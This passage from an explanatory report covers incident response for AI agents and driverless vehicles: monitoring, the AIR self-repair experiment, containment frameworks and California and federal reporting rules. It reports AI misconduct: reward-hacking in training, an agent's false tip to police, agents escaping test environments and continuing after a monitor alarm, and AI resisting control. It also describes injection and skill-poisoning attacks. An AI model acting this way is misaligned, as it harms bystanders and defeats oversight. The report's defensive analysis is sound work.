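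Requiring approval for every form would make many agents too slow to be useful. A company could require it only on websites run by police, courts, hospitals and other bodies where people might act on a false entry, and let agents use ordinary search boxes without approval. Such a list will have gaps, so the company still needs to be able to trace and correct false entries that get through.

A developer can undo a lot inside its own systems. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was learning to cheat at its tasks, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. The company has no earlier copies of outside systems, such as a police website or someone's inbox, that it can restore.

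### Telling the people affected

The owner of a website often cannot tell that an AI agent caused an incident. The Philadelphia police had the tip in their records for almost twelve weeks without knowing where it came from. If they had believed it, only Anthropic could have told them that the witness did not exist.

A useful notice gives the recipient enough information to find and correct the problem:

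- the date and time of the action, with the text or files the agent sent
- the account or network address it used
- any data it saw or copied
- what the company has already stopped, and what the recipient needs to check
- the name of a person who can answer questions

The company should send the first notice as soon as it knows whom the agent affected, even if it can't explain why the agent acted until later. A hospital that has received a false record, for example, needs to remove it that day. If recipients have passed the information on, the correction has to reach anyone they gave it to.

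This requires a separate record of every form, message, upload and new account that an agent creates outside the company. Without one, staff have to reconstruct the list from transcripts. The record uses some storage and creates a privacy risk, since it may contain customers' messages. The company should therefore restrict who can read it.

Notifying those affected is also different from public disclosure. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI employees can flag incidents for possible publication, and that disagreements go to the company's Safety Advisory Group. That may be a reasonable way to decide what the public learns, but the owner of an affected system should hear about the incident whatever the group decides, and whether or not the law requires a report.

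### Would monitoring catch the next one?

Philadelphia's 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. Only better monitoring can shorten the first part.

Anthropic acknowledges that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for detecting frequent behaviour but badly for rare events. A random sample of ten of the UK institute's 43 transcripts would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine bad runs. A company that reviews one transcript in ten has a 90% chance of missing a single false tip.

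A full search can also miss incidents. Before its July disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It overlooked another set of tests with internet access, and found the January break-in only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

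Four out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds. Let q be the chance that the search misses an incident. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all four is (1 − q)⁴. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives an upper bound on q:

(1 − q)⁴ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

A search that misses half of all incidents would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. These four also came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it widened the search. An unfamiliar kind of incident could be harder to find.

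An outside evaluator may notice what a company's own staff overlook. On 31 August, Anthropic said it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of the July incidents and the UK institute's. Such a review is most useful if the evaluator can choose which transcripts to read, because a set selected by Anthropic's search would omit whatever the search missed.

Outside assessment of OpenAI has barely begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Two days later, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that agents had escaped testing environments at least 80 times. The state has yet to prove that number, but if it is right, the assessors will have many real cases on which to test the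 monitoring.

They could also plant invented incidents among ordinary transcripts without telling the monitoring team which were invented. If a monitor found all 60 of 60 planted incidents, the rule of three suggests it would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar ones. The set should include both obvious break-ins and subtle ones, such as a single polite message on a public website.

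## The AIR experiment: a response procedure built into software agents

In the 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the agents did not clean up after themselves, so people had to trace the agents' actions and tell those affected. Most research on agent safety focuses on preventing bad actions. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, compare each planned action with a list of rules, or watch a whole run for suspicious patterns. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) point out in *AIR* that these methods help little once a bad action has got through.

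The AIR (Agent Incident Response) software adds a response procedure to an agent's working loop. Like the NIST cycle, the procedure covers detection, containment, recovery and eradication, but the agent does most of the work itself.

### From a copied file to a new rule

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. To gather information, the agent copies a sensitive system file, the list of the computer's user accounts, into an unprotected temporary folder. The request is harmless, and the agent has an ordinary reason for making the copy.

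AIR can respond because a developer has already written a rule for this kind of incident. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a remedy. The trigger is the tool that activates the rule. In this case it is the tool that runs Python code, so AIR ignores the rule when the agent uses other tools.

The check is a plain-English condition stating that a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. After the code runs, AIR has the agent inspect the folder, the latest result and its recent history, then decide whether the condition is true. Because the condition describes an outcome rather than a particular command, the rule also covers copies the agent makes with different code.

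If the condition is true, the agent follows the remedy by deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files are exposed in the working folder. AIR then ends the original task.

To prevent a repeat, AIR gives the agent a record of the incident and has it write a guardrail, a rule that applies to plans instead of results. In this example, the guardrail blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. AIR checks later plans against the guardrail before the agent acts.

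Deleting the copy does not help if someone has already read it. The guardrail is also broader than the incident requires, since many system files are harmless and an agent preparing the same report next week may need to copy one. A developer should review each new guardrail before it becomes permanent.

### Success rates

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The code agent's tasks included deleting sensitive files and installing untrusted software. An agent in a simulated home handled objects and appliances, and a third agent used a web browser, where it met phishing emails and fake accounts. Many tasks caused no incident, because the agent refused or was not capable enough. These totals add up the paper's results for each category of risk:

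| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 scored | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only 22% of its incidents. In 18 of its 25 categories, the researchers did not score repairs because the actions could not be undone.

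The researchers decided by hand whether an incident had happened and whether the response was adequate, so the results depend on their judgement. In one row of their data, for a type of programming bug, they report 25 effective guardrails but only 19 detections, which is odd because AIR writes a guardrail only after detecting an incident.

The researchers found no earlier system of this kind to compare with AIR, so they removed parts of AIR and measured the difference. Without a written remedy, the agent had to work out its own repair, and its success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. It also took about 30% longer. The 98% counts only incidents that AIR detected. Over all 47 browser incidents, the rate with the remedy is 91%, which is still a clear advantage.

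To test the guardrails, the researchers ran a sample of risky tasks three times. There were no guardrails in the first round, and AIR kept and refined the ones it derived for the later rounds:

| Agent | Tasks per round | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

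Nine guardrails were enough for 54 code incidents, so each one must cover several similar tasks. But every round used the same tasks, all of them risky. The experiment therefore shows little about how well the guardrails would handle new dangers or how often they would block harmless plans.

### False alarms and running cost

AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. The household test was fairly demanding because the safe tasks closely resembled the dangerous ones. For instance, a safe task had the agent put a potato in the microwave, while the dangerous version used a fork.

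AIR raised no false alarms in 50 tasks, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be 6%. Because AIR ends the task after an alarm, about one harmless task in 17 would fail unnecessarily at that rate. The browser result is weaker because the agent finished only 8 of its 35 safe tasks. Xiao and colleagues report no false-alarm test for the code agent, which runs Python in almost everything it does and would therefore trigger checks constantly.

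The checks also slow the agent down when nothing is wrong. Safe household tasks took 40 seconds instead of 27 (a 44% increase), and safe browser tasks took 91 instead of 65 (40%). When an incident did occur, recognising it took 7 to 12 seconds on average, depending on the agent, and repairing it took 11 to 26. Writing the guardrail took 36 to 94 seconds, but by then the agent had already dealt with the harm. The researchers suggest using a simple filter to skip unnecessary checks, or running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent.

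Writing the rules also takes developers time. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, detection rates were between 85% and 96%. A person still has to check GPT-5's rules, though. Some were too narrow, such as one about metal forks that would miss other dangerous objects in a microwave. Others called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

### What the tests leave out

The experiment used no physical machines. In one household example, the agent pours coffee over a running television, then switches the television off and wipes up the coffee. Recognising a household incident took 8.6 seconds on average. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting them, so a check this slow would have finished just before the car stopped. A physical machine needs a faster safety system that stops it before a language model has recognised the incident.

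AIR also checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, which is too late to prevent an irreversible action such as Claude's false tip to the police.

The researchers based their rules on the risk descriptions in the test collections, so they knew what kinds of incident to expect. Agents in real use also do things that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. A broad rule, such as one covering any information sent to an outside organisation, would catch more of these cases but raise more false alarms.

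No one tried to defeat AIR itself, although some browser tasks involved phishing. *SecRespond* (2026) suggests how hard it is to clean up after a real intruder. It tested 23 models on data from ten hacked computers, and no model found and planned repairs for every problem on any one computer. The models reliably found the problems that security alerts pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that had set off no alert.

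### Asking a faulty agent to repair itself

AIR relies on the agent that caused the incident to recognise and repair it. If the agent copied a file because it wrongly believed the folder was private, it may answer the check wrongly for the same reason. If hidden instructions on a web page misled the agent, they may also influence its answer. Xiao and colleagues accept that AIR becomes less reliable on complex tasks. They suggest passing cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence, but this would miss cases where the agent is confident and wrong.

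Parts of the design reduce the problem. The check runs after every use of the relevant tool, whether or not the agent has detected anything wrong. The agent has to inspect the folder or screen instead of relying on its memory of what it did. A developer has also chosen the remedy in advance, and success dropped without one, which suggests that this matters a good deal.

A separate model can also judge the repair. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose ten recovery plans and a small second model choose among them. They trained the second model on 1,130 comparisons in which people picked the better of two plans. On 50 recovery tasks, they estimate that people would prefer the resulting repair to the unaided agent's 67% of the time.

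The second model can only choose from the agent's own proposals, and the tests assume that something else has already detected the harm. The human judgements are also an uncertain standard, because people agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They tended to favour quick, narrow repairs over thorough ones, and a narrow repair could leave an intruder on a hacked computer.

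When its checks confirm an attack, the system described in *SafeHarness* (2026) restores a saved copy of the agent's files and memory and reduces what the agent may do, without asking the agent for a repair plan. It then gives back privileges in stages, for example after five steps without a violation. Five such steps are weak evidence that the agent should return to service, because an attacker can wait before acting again.

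Restoring a copy can also cause a duplicate payment or email. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat an earlier request in slightly different words, which the outside service treats as new. Before trying again, the agent should check with the service which requests it has already carried out.

A repair can also create a new danger. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines agents that get a task working again after a protective service fails, but without the protection. For instance, if a virus scanner breaks down, an agent might deliver a file by a route that skips the scan. A test that checks only whether the task was completed would count this as a success.

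### Japan's AI-IRS: control from outside

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a framework that relies less on the agent's cooperation. The framework rates an AI system on observability (how well people can follow its decisions and data while it runs) and controllability (how precisely they can limit what it does).

A company that can both see what went wrong in its agent and intervene can isolate the smallest faulty part, such as one model or one connection to an outside service, and keep the rest running. If it can stop the agent but cannot see the fault, it will probably shut down too much. If it has no means of intervening, it cannot stop the damage even when it can see the cause.

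The institute recommends a control interface that is separate from the AI system, has higher privileges, and keeps working when the system misbehaves. AIR carries out its repairs through the agent's own tools, so a fault in those tools can also disable the response.

In an invented example, a production-planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. Without the framework, staff notice only after the goods have gone, and the agent's suppliers cannot explain why it placed the order. When the framework is in place, a separate AI finds the abnormal command in the logs and a policy engine blocks the shipment while other work continues. The example illustrates the idea but does not test it, and the separate AI could misjudge the incident.

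Isolating the smallest part works better for software than for machines that move. The institute notes that agents may control robots, and disconnecting only a robot's faulty vision service could leave the robot moving without sight. The operator also has to stop any movement that depends on the disconnected part.

### Blocking an event and repairing its influence

Some agents save notes, skills and procedures from past work and reuse them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues, distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the stored item that caused it, and repairing everything derived from that item.

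Suppose an agent has saved a note that it is fine to copy system files into a temporary folder. AIR could delete the copied files and block similar plans, but the note would remain. The agent may also have turned the note into a reusable skill or passed it to another agent. The survey includes an attack called SkillJack, in which a skill survives the deletion of the record it came from.

Responders should therefore quarantine the bad item and trace what came from it before deleting anything. Chen and colleagues also want the records used for recovery kept where the agent cannot change them. If an item has spread to twelve places and responders find and repair only nine, they have repaired everything they know about, but the other three copies can still cause harm. A truthful report would list the places they checked and those they could not reach.

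A full repair has to deal with every route by which a harmful item could influence the agent again, because an attacker needs only one that works. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on blocking and containing harmful items, but little evidence that anyone can repair everything derived from them.

They also warn that new guardrails help shape the agent's later behaviour. An attacker might stage a harmless incident so that an agent using AIR learns to block useful work. Developers therefore need a way to trace each guardrail to the incident that prompted it and to withdraw the guardrail.

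### Graded responses to loss of control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, addresses much larger incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of containment. Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, class 1 restricts networks and computing more widely, and class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people. The threshold for using each class should be roughly proportional to the damage the containment would cause. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading. Against an AI that is resisting control, people would authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until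 they had verified that the threat was gone, because the system could otherwise start up again. The framework leaves out detection and verification, which is a serious gap because responders have to know whether they face an accident or an AI that is resisting control before they can choose between the two approaches.

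## Who must be told and who may order a stop

In most of the cases so far, the company running the machines decided when to stop them and whom to tell. The law gives some of that authority to regulators, police officers and emergency dispatchers. California has some of the most detailed rules, and many of those that matter for incident response are new. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) created duties towards emergency services. The California DMV wrote these duties into *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers test cars, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial services, and adopted both on 28 April 2026. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

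### Stopping one car

A company with driverless cars on California's roads must now run a dedicated phone line for emergency services and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know what the cars are doing and be able to immobilise a car, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs. A responder standing next to the car must also be able to reach such a person within 30 seconds through a voice device on the vehicle. During the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, a dispatcher waited 53 minutes for Waymo.

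The limit applies only to answering the call. The rules set no deadline for moving the car and no minimum number of staff. The company certifies that it can meet the limit and tells the DMV how it decides the number of assistants on duty. A line that answers quickly on a normal day can still fail in a blackout, when dispatchers across the city call at once, so the DMV should test it with many simultaneous calls.

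California also requires a backup communications network and a description of what the car does if the link fails. From July 2027, China's new standard requires the car itself to respond reasonably when remote help fails.

If a car has a manual override, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. Each company must also publish a plan for responders that explains how to approach the car, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power, get passengers out and tow it. It must review the plan at least once a year and update it after incidents. Trucks weighing 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the statute's voice-device and override rules, but their operators still need the emergency line.

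The California DMV also requires a safety case from anyone applying to test or deploy autonomous vehicles. The safety case must describe the company's incident response process, how the company tests it (for example, through simulations or dry runs) and how the company finds root causes. A company whose staff had never rehearsed its playbook, as appears to have been true at Cruise, would therefore have a gap in its permit application.

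### Clearing an area

Since July, a dispatcher, police officer or firefighter has been able to send a company an emergency geofencing message, which identifies an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The official can give an address, an intersection or coordinates, and must say how long the restriction will last. The company then has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet.

The company must send the instruction within two minutes, but the cars may take much longer to leave. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) is stricter than the statute. Cars inside the area must exit, no others may enter, and violations may lead to restrictions or suspension. A car stuck behind a fire engine cannot comply, however quickly the company acts.

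The power to order vehicles to leave works best when an emergency is confined to a small area, such as a burning building, and most of the fleet is elsewhere. In a citywide blackout, an order to leave could lengthen the queue for remote assistance, so an official would do better to ask the company to park its cars nearby.

The messages can be sent by any commonly available method, and the statute does not specify how to check who sent them. Someone posing as a dispatcher could use a false message to clear robotaxis from a neighbourhood. Two minutes leaves little time to investigate, so the company and each agency should agree on a code or a call-back number in advance. They can do this while the channel is being set up. The company has up to 30 business days to set it up after an official asks to use it.

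### Restricting or suspending a fleet

Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency services in August 2023, the department didn't want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

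The DMV can now order such a cut. It can also limit the areas, road types, weather and hours in which a company's cars operate, or require a person in each car. These restrictions resemble the partial stand-downs companies order themselves. The DMV's order of 11 November 2026, for example, barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways but left its city service running.

The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before it restricts or suspends a commercial permit, and 15 days before it suspends a testing permit. It can act immediately, before anyone knows the cause of an incident, if there is an "imminent hazard", which the regulations define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete.

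A company can challenge an immediate order on a commercial permit by requesting a hearing within five days. The DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force in the meantime. A company could therefore lose up to 26 days of service to a mistaken order, but delaying a justified order until after a hearing would leave the public exposed.

The California DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. Recalls of driving software often cover a whole fleet, so a company that reports a defect honestly gives the DMV grounds to stop all its cars, which could discourage reporting. Hiding a defect is still riskier, because misrepresenting safety information is also grounds for immediate suspension and would damage the company's credibility.

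To get a restriction on commercial service lifted, the company has to satisfy the DMV that it has dealt with the problem. The regulations do not specify what evidence is enough, so companies and the DMV have to work that out for each fault.

### Traffic notices and stalled cars

A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice records the alleged violation, its time and place, and the car's number plate. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it a priority because the driving looked dangerous.

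The notice carries no automatic fine. The California Legislature specified that it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute it. Critics complained that the bill did not say what happens after a notice, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. The 2026 regulations partly address this. The DMV can demand video and sensor data about the incident, and a company that fails to respond to a formal request for information risks its permit. Twenty notices about the same intersection could also reveal a fault that no single officer would recognise.

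After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company employee at the scene. Someone has to look for a notice left in an empty car, so the depot should check each car after a stop.

The new rules also require reports on immobilised cars, monthly for driverless test cars and quarterly for commercial ones. The reports must state how long the car blocked the lane, how someone moved it and whether it obstructed emergency services. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, so a car that blocked an intersection for 40 minutes and then drove off by itself would not appear in these reports. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's crews and first responders moved 64 cars, so at most about 4% of the 1,593 stops would have counted.

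### Federal crash reports and recalls

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the main federal reporting duty. It was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June, and runs for three years from the date of issue. It applies to companies on NHTSA's list and covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

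The company must report a crash within five calendar days if anyone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle has to be towed. Crashes that cause only property damage, generally above $1,000, go into a report due by the 15th of the following month. The maximum penalty for a late, incomplete or false report is $27,874 per violation per day.

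The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint. It keeps running while the company checks whether the notice is accurate. If the company lacks some of the information on the due date, it must send what it has and explain what is missing.

The order covers only crashes. None of Waymo's 24 reported freeway entries in 2026 caused one, so none would have required a crash report. NHTSA learned of them through the separate recall duty. Under a federal rule, Part 573, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer largely controls when it makes that determination, which is one reason a recall notice can arrive weeks after the first incident.

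California requires companies to send the DMV copies of the crash and defect reports they file with NHTSA. Crash reports are due on the federal timetable, and defect reports are due the day the company files them with NHTSA. If NHTSA withdraws its crash-reporting order, companies in California will still have to report crashes to the DMV on the same terms.

The state also requires a recorder that saves at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and keeps it for three years. That minimum would miss the worst part of the Cruise crash, because the car began to drag the woman almost two seconds after hitting her. A company should keep recording until someone has secured the car.

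### AI incidents and vehicle cyberattacks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models, defined by the computing power used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

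The definition is narrow. It covers tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and losing control of a model, but in both cases only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Claude's false murder tip injured nobody, so it probably would not have counted.

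In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline falls to 10 days for a death and to 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

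The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Postponing the rules that define a high-risk system would in effect postpone the reporting duty too. Ordinary road vehicles are mostly outside these provisions because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

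UN Regulation 155 is part of that approval system and covers cyberattacks on road vehicles. The EU and many other countries apply it, but the United States does not. A manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks, respond within a reasonable time and keep the data needed to analyse what happened. It must also report the results to the approval authority at least once a year, or more often if relevant. An annual report comes too late to help contain an attack, so the duty to monitor and respond matters more for incident response.

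| Event | Law | Recipient | Deadline | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with injury, a struck pedestrian, an airbag or a tow | NHTSA crash order | NHTSA | 5 calendar days after notice | Standard form, with reasons for any gaps |
| Crash with property damage only | NHTSA crash order | NHTSA | 15th of the following month | Standard form |
| Either crash, in California | California DMV rules | DMV | Same as federal | Full federal report |
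| Safety defect | Part 573 | NHTSA, with a copy to the California DMV | 5 working days after determination; copy on the day of filing | Vehicles affected, defect, history and remedy |
| Police notice of a violation | California DMV rules | DMV | 72 hours after receipt; 24 if priority | Violation, time, place and number plate |
| Immobilised driverless car | California DMV rules | DMV | Monthly for test cars, quarterly for commercial cars | Duration, how it was moved, any obstruction of responders |
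| Critical safety incident with an advanced AI model | SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, plain description, whether internal use was involved |
| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | AI Act, Article 73, once applicable | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Initial report, which may be incomplete |
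| Cyberattack on a road vehicle | UN Regulation 155 | Approval authority or its technical service | At least yearly | Attacks found and whether defences still work |

### A hacked delivery robot and its clocks

Suppose a company on NHTSA's list runs small driverless delivery vehicles on California streets. At 2 pm on Monday 7 December 2026, an intruder takes control of one. It runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, who goes to hospital. The company hears about it within minutes. It calls the emergency services and stops the vehicle, and then several clocks start at different times:

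- **Police notice.** An officer who saw the vehicle run the light gives a company employee a priority notice at 3 pm. The DMV must have it by 3 pm on Tuesday.
- **Crash report.** NHTSA and the DMV must have the report by Saturday 12 December. The order extends its other deadlines when they fall on a weekend, but not this one.
- **Defect report.** On Monday 14 December, engineers determine that the flaw the intruder used is a safety defect in every vehicle. The company has until Monday 21 December to notify NHTSA.
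- **AI report.** The vehicle runs on an advanced AI model from another company. On Thursday 10 December, that developer discovers that the intruder altered the model's weights and that this led to the injury. It has until 25 December to report under SB 53, or 24 hours if other people are in imminent danger.

SB 53 probably would not apply if the intruder used a stolen password to steer the vehicle and left the model alone, so its reporting deadline might never start. The duty to report also falls on the model's developer, who may know nothing about the crash. The delivery company's contract should therefore require each side to alert the other within hours.

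The crash might fall outside NHTSA's order if the intruder switched off the driving system more than 30 seconds before the impact and steered by remote control. The company probably won't know by the Saturday deadline whether this happened, but it should still file on time and state that it has not yet confirmed which system was in control. Even if the report turns out to be unnecessary, filing it takes a few hours of work and avoids the risk of penalties for missing a required report.

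The order might not cover a robot that travels on pavements either, because it applies to vehicles made primarily for public roads. In Europe, Regulation 155 would not cover such a robot, though other EU rules on connected products might. If the robot counted as a high-risk AI system and Article 73 applied, the provider would have at most 15 days to report the injury, or 10 if the pedestrian died.

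Article 73 also bars the provider, before it tells the authorities, from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. Repairing the robot by reinstalling its software on the first afternoon could do that. The provider can still switch the robot off and copy its storage.

One person should keep a single log of when the company learned each fact, since every deadline depends on one of those times. The teams handling safety, security and AI can then write separate reports from the same record without contradicting each other.

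### Fast reports and wrong early facts

A regulator that learns of a crash quickly can look for the same fault in other fleets, restrict service before another crash and ask the company to preserve evidence. Speed matters most for common-cause failures, because other vehicles with the same software are still on the road.

Early accounts are often wrong or incomplete, as the first news stories about the Cruise crash were. A regulator acting on one could ground the wrong fleet. Filling in forms also leaves a company's engineers less time to investigate.

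NHTSA has lengthened its crash-reporting deadlines. Its previous order required a first report of the most serious crashes within one day and an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The new five-day deadline should give companies time to recover the vehicle's data and interview witnesses. Five days is a long time to wait when a fault is suspected in a whole fleet, but a company can still phone the regulator on the first day.

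More time would not have fixed Cruise's incomplete reports, because news of the dragging had not reached the person drafting them.

A company can report an incident quickly, before it is certain of the facts, if the first report can be corrected later. Such a report separates what the company has confirmed from what it suspects, and gives the source of each fact and the date of the next update. For the delivery robot, it could read: "The vehicle hit a pedestrian at 2 pm. Camera footage confirms this. We suspect unauthorised access but have not confirmed it. We will update this report on Wednesday." If the suspicion proves wrong, the company can withdraw it without having misled anyone.

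The law mostly supports reporting early and updating later. Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete initial report, and California's SB 53 allows amendments. NHTSA requires an update by the 15th of the month after a company learns something materially new about a serious crash. Each update must be complete in itself, so nobody has to piece together several versions. This still allows a long delay, since a company that learns something on 1 March has until 15 April, 45 days later, to report it. A company that finds an outright error in a report should contact the agency as soon as possible.

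California's rules are stricter about errors. The DMV can suspend a permit, with notice, over "incorrect or misleading information" in any submission, and the text makes no exception for honest mistakes. A cautious lawyer might therefore cut the first report to almost nothing. The DMV could prevent this by stating publicly that it will not penalise companies for early statements that they clearly marked as unconfirmed and promptly corrected.

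## How a response plan should choose a containment step

The law determines who must be told about an incident and who may order a stop, but it rarely determines which containment step is safest. Neither stopping nor clearing the road works as a standing order, since the Wuhan robotaxis caused collisions by stopping in traffic and the Cruise car injured a woman by trying to move out of traffic.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, found a related gap in European regulations and international standards, which require a car in trouble to reach a minimal risk condition but barely cover what happens next. Under EU rules, the car may leave that condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The rules contain no procedure for a fault that won't clear on its own, such as a broken sensor. In that case, a remote operator has to choose between leaving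 the car where it is, sending it back into traffic, and letting it "limp" to a better place.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Kind of incident | First detector | Containment step | Harm the step could cause | Who had authority | Evidence for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Safety failure | The car, which misread the collision | Automatic pullover; fleet pause three weeks later | Dragging the woman | The car's software, then Cruise's leaders and the DMV | DMV demanded a root-cause analysis and tests |
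| Waymo blackout, 2025 | Safety failure | Unclear: Waymo or the mayor | Suspend rides, park the cars | Recalled cars had to cross dark junctions | Waymo | Power mostly back |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan, 2026 | Safety failure, cause unpublished | Passengers | Cars stopped where they were | Rear-end collisions, stranded passengers | The cars' software, then police and the city | None published |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Unexpected behaviour | Mostly unpublished | Keep cars off freeways | Longer routes past more junctions | Waymo, then the DMV | No test results published in summer; DMV now wants proof |
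| Amazon motor cut-offs, 2024 | Safety failure | Unpublished | Pause deliveries a month later | Late parcels | Amazon; FAA for the restart | Over 5,000 test flights |
| Amazon and the crane, 2025 | Safety failure | The crane operator | Pause Arizona deliveries | Late parcels | Amazon | Internal review, extra inspections |
| Jeep, 2015 | Security compromise (demonstration) | Researchers | Block a port on the mobile network | None to driving | Sprint | Software update, car by car |
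| Unitree, 2025 | Security compromise (demonstration) | Researchers | Isolate each robot | Missed updates | Each owner | No confirmed fix for some flaws |
| Claude's false tip, 2026 | Unexpected behaviour | Anthropic | Suspend live internet in internal tests | Missing faults that only live sites reveal | Anthropic | Confirmed security and monitoring |
| OpenAI escape, 2026 | Unexpected behaviour | Automatic monitor | Stop the run, pause training | Lost research time | OpenAI | Gap closed, more red-teaming |
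| AIR experiment, 2026 | Unexpected behaviour | The agent's own check | Delete the file, end the task | Ending harmless tasks | The agent, under a developer's rule | New guardrail |

In the most common failure, the machine was wrong about its own situation when it chose what to do. The Cruise car wrongly registered a side collision, and the Amazon drones registered a landing while still about 200 feet up.

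In both the crane and OpenAI incidents, the person or monitor that noticed the problem could not stop the system. The crane operator felt the first drone hit but had no way to stop the second one from taking off. OpenAI's monitor raised the alarm promptly, but the model kept running.

The return-to-service column has the weakest evidence. Several operators restarted because outside conditions had improved or because they had found nothing wrong in an internal review.

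Containment steps for software and physical machines differ mainly in whom they harm. Ending an AI agent's job usually means its operator loses some work, whereas stopping a vehicle can injure bystanders.

In a fleet, one cause can also stop many machines in the same place, and a place that suits one car may not have room for five. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such stops. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the traffic lanes of narrow streets and could not clear them. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over because of severe weather, as their designers intended, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

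### A rule for comparing steps

A planner can compare containment steps by estimating how much injury each is likely to cause from now until the incident is over:

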